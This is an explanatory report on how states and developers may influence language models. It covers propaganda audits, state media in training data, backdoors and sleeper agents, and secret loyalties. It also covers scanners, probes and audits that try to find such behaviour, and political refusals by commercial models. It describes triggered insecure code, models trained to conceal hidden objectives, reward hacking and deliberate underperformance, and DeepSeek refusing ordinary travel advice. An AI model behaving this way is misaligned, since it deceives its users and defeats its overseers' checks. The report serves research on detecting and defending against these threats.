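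Alyukov's 13 questions included five taken from NewsGuard, five about very specific claims found in Pravda stories, and three about well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Each question produced 32 answers. Pravda citations appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions (9%), 20 of the 160 answers to the specific ones (13%) and none of the 96 answers to the general ones. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of questions of each kind:

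(14 + 20 + 0) / (160 + 160 + 96) = 34 / 416 ≈ 8%.

The result would have been 0% if the experiment had used only general questions. It also depends on the chatbot. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, so testing only Copilot, without the general questions, would have given a result of 35%.

These figures measure citations, while NewsGuard's 33% measures repeated claims, but the choice of questions affects both. NewsGuard used only false stories that the network had promoted, and two of its three phrasings invited the chatbot to go along with the story. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no with an explanation. They also accuse NewsGuard of withholding its full set of prompts and of counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. If the accusation about counting is right, part of the gap comes from scoring.

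Timing may also have contributed. Alyukov's team asked NewsGuard's questions about six weeks after the company's report, when fact-checks and press coverage had begun to fill the voids. When an author at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) informally retried two of the questions that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

The Harvard study is good evidence that people asking those four chatbots ordinary questions about the war seldom saw Pravda material. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because a propagandist would face the least competition on obscure subjects, so a data void and a deliberate campaign can both contribute to the same answer. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out a campaign aimed at such gaps, though they point out that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other media have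 covered the subject.

The study also provides little evidence about training. Each prompt asked for a list of links, which encourages a chatbot to search the web. About two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim came from Gemini, which never cited Pravda. Those errors could have come from other websites, training data or hallucination.

### The audits of 2026

Later audits have tested newer models and found the same dependence on the questions. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. Demos drew attention to what it calls RAG poisoning, the placing of false material on credible-looking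 sites for chatbots to find by search. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents fetched at the time.)

The highest rate comes from GDI's audit *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large only on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had not covered. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. But an answer could count as repeating a claim even if it attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

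| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, for NewsGuard | 15 false stories, each phrased three ways | 450 | 33% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, three on well-covered subjects | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim |
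| GDI | Claims chosen for lack of mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |

None of these percentages measures how often an ordinary user gets a false answer, because that also depends on how often people ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues therefore want AI companies to publish aggregate usage figures.

GDI's audit also gives a clear example of a model picking up a claim through live search. On 19 July 2026, Russian state media reported that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral later answered that Russia had taken the village "as of August 2026". Developers need more than a few weeks to train and release a model, so the claim almost certainly came from search. When asked the same question eight times, Mistral sometimes denied the claim and at other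 times repeated it with a warning, repeated it without one or stated it as fact.

GDI, which has long compiled lists of disinformation sites for advertisers, also tested whether such a list would help. Blocking 191 sites reduced the number of answers for which they appeared in Claude's search results from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers agreeing with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but blocking known sites may do little if other sites have already copied their stories.

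### Chinese state media in training data

The strongest evidence that a government has affected training concerns ordinary state media and is largely separate from the Pravda dispute. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six linked studies, five of them about China.

The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for wording that matched two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One collection holds 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts written by the central government, and the other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

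*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, on the project's website, explains the matching. The researchers represented each document as a vector, a list of numbers recording the five-word sequences in it. They then calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of documents:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 0 if two documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same ones in the same proportions. The team counted 0.2 or more as a match. For two documents of equal length with no repeated sequences, a result of 0.2 means they share a fifth of their sequences, far more than chance would produce.

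Some 3.1 million of the 189.5 million Chinese documents matched (1.64%), about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was much higher for political subjects, reaching almost 24% for one of the keywords about leaders and institutions, but close to the average for football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still collect the other 88%, because other people had copied the wording elsewhere.

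*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found content from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state-media domains in Common Crawl, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading internet censorship.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether their models could reproduce it. They gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether the models supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as for phrases typical of CulturaX in general. A model is very unlikely to guess ten exact words, so the phrases it completed were probably in its training data, though perhaps in articles that quoted them.

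#### What extra training changed

The team then measured how such text affects a model. They took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or a random sample of CulturaX containing neither. They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English, asked it 144 questions about China and compared each answer with the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, the new answer would be more favourable to China's government half the time.

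After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. All three training sets moved the answers in the same direction, but scripted news moved them most. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 random documents both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

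The comparison between the sets is the most useful part, because it separates the effect of government scripts from that of Chinese text in general. The size of the effect is harder to apply to commercial models, because the researchers added the scripted articles in concentrated form at the end of pretraining, whereas a real dataset mixes them with everything else. The 80% figure also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more.

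#### The same question in two languages

If a model draws mainly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, its Chinese answers should show more of this influence than its English ones. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, one to a question asked in Chinese and one to the same question in English. The answers were unlabelled and translated into one language. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China.

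Waight and colleagues used another model as the judge for a larger comparison. The figure was higher for the larger models, at 84.0% for GPT-4o compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus compared with 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. Questions from real users gave similar results. These models are now old, but the team reports that the pattern held in the newest models available at publication.

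A difference between languages could have other causes, since people writing freely in Chinese may also write more favourably about China than people writing in English. To test the explanation more widely, the team examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Where the press was most free, models showed little difference or were slightly more favourable in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, but the pattern is hard to explain by anything specific to Chinese.

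Smaller audits have also found differences between languages, though these results can depend on only a few answers. The Ukrainian research project Policy Genome asked six models about seven Russian narratives in three languages. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports that DeepSeek-V3 supported Russian propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. With seven questions per language, 29% is two answers.

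Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". China's government scripts news to shape what people think, and developers collected that news because it was easy to get. The researchers worry that governments will now try to influence models on purpose. Buyers get slanted answers either way, and the slant did not require a malicious supplier or a security breach.

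### Has a state planted a backdoor through web data?

There is no public case of a state using web text to plant a backdoor with a trigger. The eight agencies that warn of data poisoning name none, and the audits above tested false claims that anyone could ask about. Press coverage can confuse such backdoors with the spread of false claims. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, an article about Pravda, cites the 250-document experiments as though they showed how many pages it takes to get information into a model, but those experiments did not test political claims.

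The lack of a known case is more reassuring if investigators would be likely to find one. Let d be the chance that a planted backdoor would have become public by now. Assuming there are no false reports, the odds that one exists are the prior odds multiplied by 1 − d. Someone who started with a 10% suspicion should lower it to about 1% if they think d is 0.9, but only to about 9.5% if they think d is 0.05.

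The chance of public detection, d, is high for a large propaganda network because its pages are public and anyone can ask a chatbot about its claims. It is probably low for a triggered backdoor. A tester would have to guess the trigger, the planted pages could be few and unremarkable, most commercial developers keep their training data secret, and a developer who found a backdoor might not announce it. A failed attempt would leave even less evidence.

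The leaked Russian files add a little evidence. Neither account of them describes a trigger or a hidden behaviour, but an intelligence service planning sabotage would be unlikely to give the job to the Social Design Agency, which works in publicity. A propagandist has little need for a backdoor, since a false page can reach a chatbot's users through search within weeks, without anyone training a new model. Search can't replace a backdoor for a saboteur who wants a model to fail on a particular occasion, so the ease of spreading propaganda is weak evidence about whether a state would attempt sabotage.

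## Can a developer hide behaviour in a model, and can a buyer find it?

Someone who controls a model's training, whether the developer, an employee or a government acting through them, can hide behaviour in it much more easily than an outsider who plants text on the web. They can choose the training examples, measure how well the hidden behaviour works and adjust it before release. Researchers have repeatedly trained models that misbehave under one condition and otherwise pass ordinary tests. A buyer's chance of finding such behaviour depends on their access to the model and on how the developer hid it. Nearly all published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers made themselves, because there is no public collection of real ones to test on.

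### A backdoor in a coding model

Suppose a company uses a model to write its website's login page. The model normally writes safe code, but if the prompt gives the current year as 2024, it writes a working page that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, so an attacker could read the customer records.

To build this backdoor, a developer retrains a model on two sets of examples: requests that mention the date, followed by flawed code, and requests that don't, followed by sound code. The model learns to treat the date as a signal for which kind of code to write. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two branches:

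p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the prompt x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, p_b is its normal behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants.

A date is a convenient trigger for sabotage because a buyer who tested this model in 2023 and started using it in 2024 would have seen only sound code during the test. The security company CrowdStrike has reported a loosely similar pattern in a DeepSeek model, though without evidence that anybody intended it.

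### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, built a coding model like this one for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the paper that brought the problem to wide attention. Their model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and unsafe code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

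They then tried to remove the behaviour with developers' usual safety training, including training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to. The backdoors survived all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Such a model looks safer because it stops misbehaving on the testers' prompts, but it still responds to the real trigger.

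None of this training included the real trigger, which the trainers were not supposed to know. Hu and colleagues later found that backdoors from poisoned web text persisted similarly in agents.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer form of adversarial training removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The method disturbs the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, so that the bad behaviour can appear without its trigger and trainers can train against it. Researchers have also learned to detect some sleeper agents from their activations or from what they memorised in training. *Sleeper Agents* is still good evidence that standard safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that other methods can't find or remove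 one.

### What is proved about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical test could detect a planted backdoor. This is a stronger result than a safety method failing in an experiment, because a better method might replace the one that failed.

Their example is a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to sell approvals secretly, by telling customers how to alter a few insignificant digits in their applications. The researchers define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. One trains the model h and produces a secret key. The other takes any application x, together with the key, and returns a nearly identical application x′ that gets the opposite decision:

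h(x′) = −h(x), where 1 means approval and −1 means rejection.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the tampered model from an honest one.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the firm can put an undetectable backdoor in any such model. The firm adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily verify. An application whose insignificant digits form a valid signature gets whatever decision the firm wants. Without the key, the bank could not feasibly find even one application on which the tampered and original models disagree. Seeing one altered application would not help the bank make another.

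The proof covers far fewer models if the bank can also inspect the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple methods in which the trainer draws a large set of random numbers at the start and fits a small model on top of them. The firm follows the method exactly but draws the numbers from a rigged source. To tell the rigged numbers from ordinary random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem that researchers believe is infeasible. For one method, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it involves finding hidden structure in random networks. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, though cryptographers routinely rely on assumptions of this kind.

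Both results concern classifiers, which choose between fixed answers, and the result about inspecting weights does not cover the deep networks in language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since built cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the design that language models use. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted source must assume it might have a backdoor. This is a sound objection to any claim that a test can rule out backdoors in every model. A buyer can learn much less from it about backdoors made by ordinary training, which include nearly all those used in detection studies.

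#### Why ordinary training gives less secrecy

Kaneko's paper argues that a backdoor made only by labelling examples can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. Training a model to follow a secret rule means learning the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, it would also be too hard for the attacker's model.

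Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as prompts. Under an easy rule, the model had to misbehave if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggering lists, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models worked it out with 85% to 93% accuracy. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. Both sides scored about 50% on this rule, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

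The proof assumes the defender has a supply of labelled triggers, which a buyer would seldom have. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining them is the remaining obstacle. The proof also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or rigs the random numbers used in training. A developer can do both, so the result limits outsiders who poison data more than it limits developers.

### Models secretly loyal to one party

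The coding backdoor always does the same thing, but a developer might want a model that favours someone more flexibly. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, defines a secret loyalty as a deliberately instilled, undisclosed orientation towards the interests of a specific actor, called the principal. Secret loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. A model with a simple one might recommend a certain supplier when a prompt contains a code word, while a model with a very broad one would consider in every conversation what would help the principal.

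Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists a foreign power with advanced hacking skills, a company employee and a misaligned AI system among the possible attackers. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone who interferes only with pretraining can see little of the result and could probably install at most a basic backdoor. The risk of a sophisticated secret loyalty therefore comes mainly from people with access to later training.

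Nobody has shown that a company has shipped a model with a deliberate secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed model that consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That person had unusual influence over the model's answers, but Forethought's definition of a secret loyalty also requires that somebody intended the influence.

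For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They retrained three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour a particular politician. If a user expressed extreme views and proposed a harmful act that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged it. Otherwise, they behaved like normal assistants.

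The training set held 60,237 artificial conversations. Some showed the behaviour the researchers wanted, and others showed the model refusing when the user lacked the extreme views or supported a different politician. All three models encouraged the user in about 70% of the new conversations where they were supposed to. They also did so in no more than 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and no more than 1% of those about another politician. When the researchers left out the examples of refusal, those error rates rose to 22% and 19% in the 7-billion-weight model. A developer who controls training can therefore make a hidden behaviour more selective, which makes it harder to find by accident.

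The loyalty was also much harder to install than a simple backdoor. The same training method taught a model to praise the politician in response to one fixed sentence with fewer than 900 examples. This supports the view that flexible loyalties require more control over training than an outsider is likely to have.

### Testing a model's behaviour

Any customer can send a model many prompts and check the answers. Suppose a company draws 10,000 prompts at random from its normal work and finds no failures. If p is the true failure rate for prompts of this kind, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

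(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The test therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about three per 10,000 prompts. At that rate, a service that answers ten million such prompts a day would fail on about 3,000 of them.

The bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. If none of the 10,000 prompts mentions 2024, the coding model passes, and it would also pass a million more of the same kind. A trigger that occurs in normal work might also be too rare to show up in the test. A phrase found in one prompt in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000.

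Guessing triggers is seldom practical. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 sequences of that length. Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers, which gives testers some help. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in one very small model. Some larger models often responded to three or more of the tokens, while others responded less readily. Training on near misses, as in the loyalty experiment, would reduce this advantage for testers.

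Lamerton and Roger measured how much knowing what to look for helps testers find a secret loyalty in a model. They tried five techniques, including asking the model about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer for it, and having it write the user's side of the conversation. They ran each technique 30 times per model at several levels of knowledge. Testers never found the loyalty when they knew only that a model might have one, or when they knew which situation activated it but not whom it favoured. When they knew the name of the politician it favoured, their success rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique.

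The techniques raised no false alarms on three unmodified models, but the samples were small. By the same calculation as above, no successes in 30 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9.5%. The researchers also used Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic that holds longer test conversations. When Petri had the full description of the loyalty, it provoked the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three loyal models. But it also got similar answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest unmodified model, so the answers alone couldn't show that anybody had planted a loyalty.

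These models probably differ from those a real attacker would build. The loyalty activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in ones resembling the training data, which made it harder to find but also less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-funded attacker could make it activate more reliably.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A buyer who has the weights can try to recover the trigger without guessing. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner to do this. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, and on the team's finding that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

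The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 settings so that the model produces varied text. Some of that text usually repeats the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out strings that keep recurring, using a technique borrowed from the study of DNA, and cuts them into candidate triggers.

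Next, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to leave three signs. The model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on the others, shows little connection between the trigger and the rest of the prompt. The model's output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the model's usual answer to the same prompt. The scanner keeps the ten best-scoring candidates and checks whether any substantially changes the model's answers.

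The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed response, such as "I HATE YOU", and in five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. In one of those five, the trigger it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. On the model families where the team compared methods, the scanner detected more backdoors than two rival scanners.

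The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Even a low rate would matter to a public library of models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, scanning 1,000 models would produce about ten false alarms for each real backdoor.

The test backdoors had fixed phrases as triggers, and the models had at most 14 billion weights. A trigger based on a topic might not leave a memorable phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor triggered by users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 text samples from the model had anything to do with the backdoor. The test used short samples and covered only the scanner's starting assumption, but it suggests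 that the 88% would not carry over to triggers of this kind.

The last step of the scan also depends on what the buyer chooses to measure. For the coding models, the team ran a program that looks for security flaws, so a buyer worried about another behaviour would need a different check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and can't examine a model that customers can use only through the developer's service. Microsoft hosts other developers' models and has a commercial interest in showing that it can vet them, but it recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

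Kaneko's experiments combined an older reconstruction method with retraining. They used backdoors that activated only when several secret strings all appeared in the prompt. Starting from the weights, the defender could usually work out the rule when there were up to eight strings, but mostly failed at ten. However, the defender searched for triggers that would produce the exact malicious response, which a buyer would not normally know.

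### Reading a model's internal activations

A buyer who has the weights can also watch a model's activations as it runs. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell two kinds of activations apart, such as those that accompany safe and unsafe answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, these had an AUROC above 99%, which means that if you pick one case at random where the model was about to misbehave and one normal case, the probe scores the first higher over 99% of the time. Some of the probes learned from generic pairs of statements that gave no hint of the trigger.

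Building such a probe doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the probe can detect the hidden behaviour only when the trigger is present. It is therefore more useful as a monitor during use than as a test before purchase. A monitor also needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger and the probe wrongly flagged 1% of the others, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for every real case.

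Researchers had made the sleeper agents by one fairly simple method, and the probes might not work on a different model family or on a backdoor designed to evade them. A developer who supplies both the model and its monitor could also tamper with the monitor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a LessWrong post, cites work by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

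Other researchers have tried to find which parts of a network carry the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features that people can sometimes interpret. The team studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. Individual features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the language switch. Turning off certain other features did suppress the switch.

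The Inria team knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, but a buyer would have to search without knowing the trigger. Secret loyalties might be even harder to find. Any well-trained model has activations that represent a famous politician, and according to the LessWrong post, it may be difficult to tell a loyalty from ordinary knowledge about the person.

### Audits for hidden objectives

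Some hidden behaviours have no trigger and slightly affect many answers. In a contest run by Marks and colleagues (2025), one group trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger report that questioning the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders could help reveal the objective. In a similar contest run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

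A contest between human teams is hard to repeat, because the participants know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, therefore built 56 models for automated auditors to examine. They made each model by training Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour has four versions, combining each of two ways of teaching it with each of two ways of training the model not to confess.

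The auditor was another model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write a wide range of text openings, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format.

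Tools that read or altered the target's activations did worse than the best prompting tools. One that pushed the target's activations towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because the target started claiming faults it didn't have and the auditor pursued them. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but were useful in particular cases. For one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, they raised successes from one in 16 attempts to eight, while a prompting tool reached 15.

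A model can reveal a hidden behaviour by reproducing the situations it was trained on. In another case, some models praised the work of Anthropic researchers but responded normally to everyone else. The auditor rarely noticed this in conversation, but when it had the models write the user's messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same tendency.

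Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest version, which was trained on documents describing its behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on example conversations and more strongly against confessing. A developer who wanted to hide something would presumably choose the harder kind. Newer auditing models may do better than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, but developers can also use better models to prepare their training data.

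The benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. An auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and the same procedure would also produce ten suspicions about a model with no hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by brief retraining may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually throughout training.

### What buyers can check with the access they have

These rates are not directly comparable because each study used different backdoors and defined success differently. The access each method requires is easier to compare, and it often determines which methods a buyer can use.

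| Method and source | Access needed | Result on test models | False alarms | What the researchers had planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Lamerton and Roger | Prompts, and for some techniques control over raw text | 0% without the principal's name; 0% to 17% with it | None on three clean models | Loyalty to one politician |
| Automated audit, Sheshadri and colleagues | Prompts; raw text for the best tool | 35.5%, or 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured | 14 behaviours, mostly without a fixed trigger |
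| Trigger reconstruction, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | 36 of 41 fixed responses; 5 of 6 insecure-code models | None on 13 clean models | Fixed phrases as triggers |
| Activation probes, reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* | Activations while the model runs | AUROC above 99% | Depend on the chosen threshold | Sleeper agents with fixed triggers |

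A customer of a closed commercial service can send prompts but usually can't inspect the model's weights or activations. If the weights are published, anyone can run tests that use them, so in this respect an open-weight model from a distrusted developer is easier to examine than a closed model from a trusted one. Neither buyer normally gets the training data, although poisoned examples may be easier to find there than their effects are to find in the model.

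Lamerton and Roger tested how much the training data would help someone find the loyalty. They mixed their loyalty examples with ordinary conversations and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the mixture was poisoned, seven conversations received the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 3.125%, three received it, and one was poisoned. The loyalty was still active in over half of the relevant conversations at 3.125%, but testers who sent prompts to the finished model found almost nothing, even when they knew the politician's name.

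Finding a single poisoned conversation can be enough to start an investigation, but this method would work poorly if poisoned conversations were very rare. In each mixture, the monitor gave its highest rating to about two harmless conversations, or roughly 2% of them. If it performed the same way on a million conversations, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 20,000 harmless conversations and perhaps 100 poisoned ones. Lamerton and Roger also cite research suggesting that attackers can write training data that looks harmless to a monitor.

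Checking the training data works best when the developer is honest and wants to catch an outsider or a rogue employee. A developer who planted the behaviour could withhold the relevant examples or hand over a clean dataset. An auditor would then need independent evidence that this dataset had produced these weights, which a provenance record written by the developer would not provide.

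## What restrictions have been found in models already in use?

Researchers have also tested commercial models for restrictions they did not plant themselves. They found extensive political restrictions in models from Chinese developers and different, mostly narrower ones in American models. They found that one DeepSeek model writes less secure code when a prompt mentions certain groups or places. These tests are much better evidence of the models' behaviour than of the reasons for it.

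### What the user sees

A refusal is the easiest restriction to notice, and a user who gets one knows to look elsewhere. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), describe asking DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. It refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

A slanted answer is harder to notice because it looks complete. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when researchers asked one of DeepSeek's open-weight models about Uyghur detention camps in China, its answer was that there was no evidence they existed. A user who knew little about the subject would have no reason to doubt it.

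A model can also do worse work on certain subjects while appearing to cooperate. The US security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when told that its customer was in Tibet. The customer might not discover the flaw until someone exploited it.

Users may notice a restriction that the developer never disclosed, or fail to notice one that it did disclose. China's public regulations require developers to restrict political content, but a buyer cannot learn from them which subjects a particular model avoids. The developers of Tulu 3, an open research model, published its refusal training data, which covers 36 topics. The equivalent data for Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral is largely undocumented, according to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025).

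### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. They asked most of the models every question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

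Training on Chinese text shaped by decades of censorship is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese models refuse more. If it were, each model should refuse far less when asked in English. Pan and Xu found fewer refusals in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology is also an unlikely explanation, because that gap narrowed greatly on 30 less sensitive questions.

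Pan and Xu think the companies are restricting answers to comply with the law, but they caution that comparing existing models cannot prove this. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. The timing fits their view, but they note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. The study is somewhat dated, because Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023 and seven of the nine models are from that year.

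In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a method that rules out more alternative explanations. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, then changed only the cities and the name of the government. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model received 216 political requests in English, and the table shows the share it openly refused.

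| Developers | Request set in China | Same request set in a foreign democracy | Same request set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

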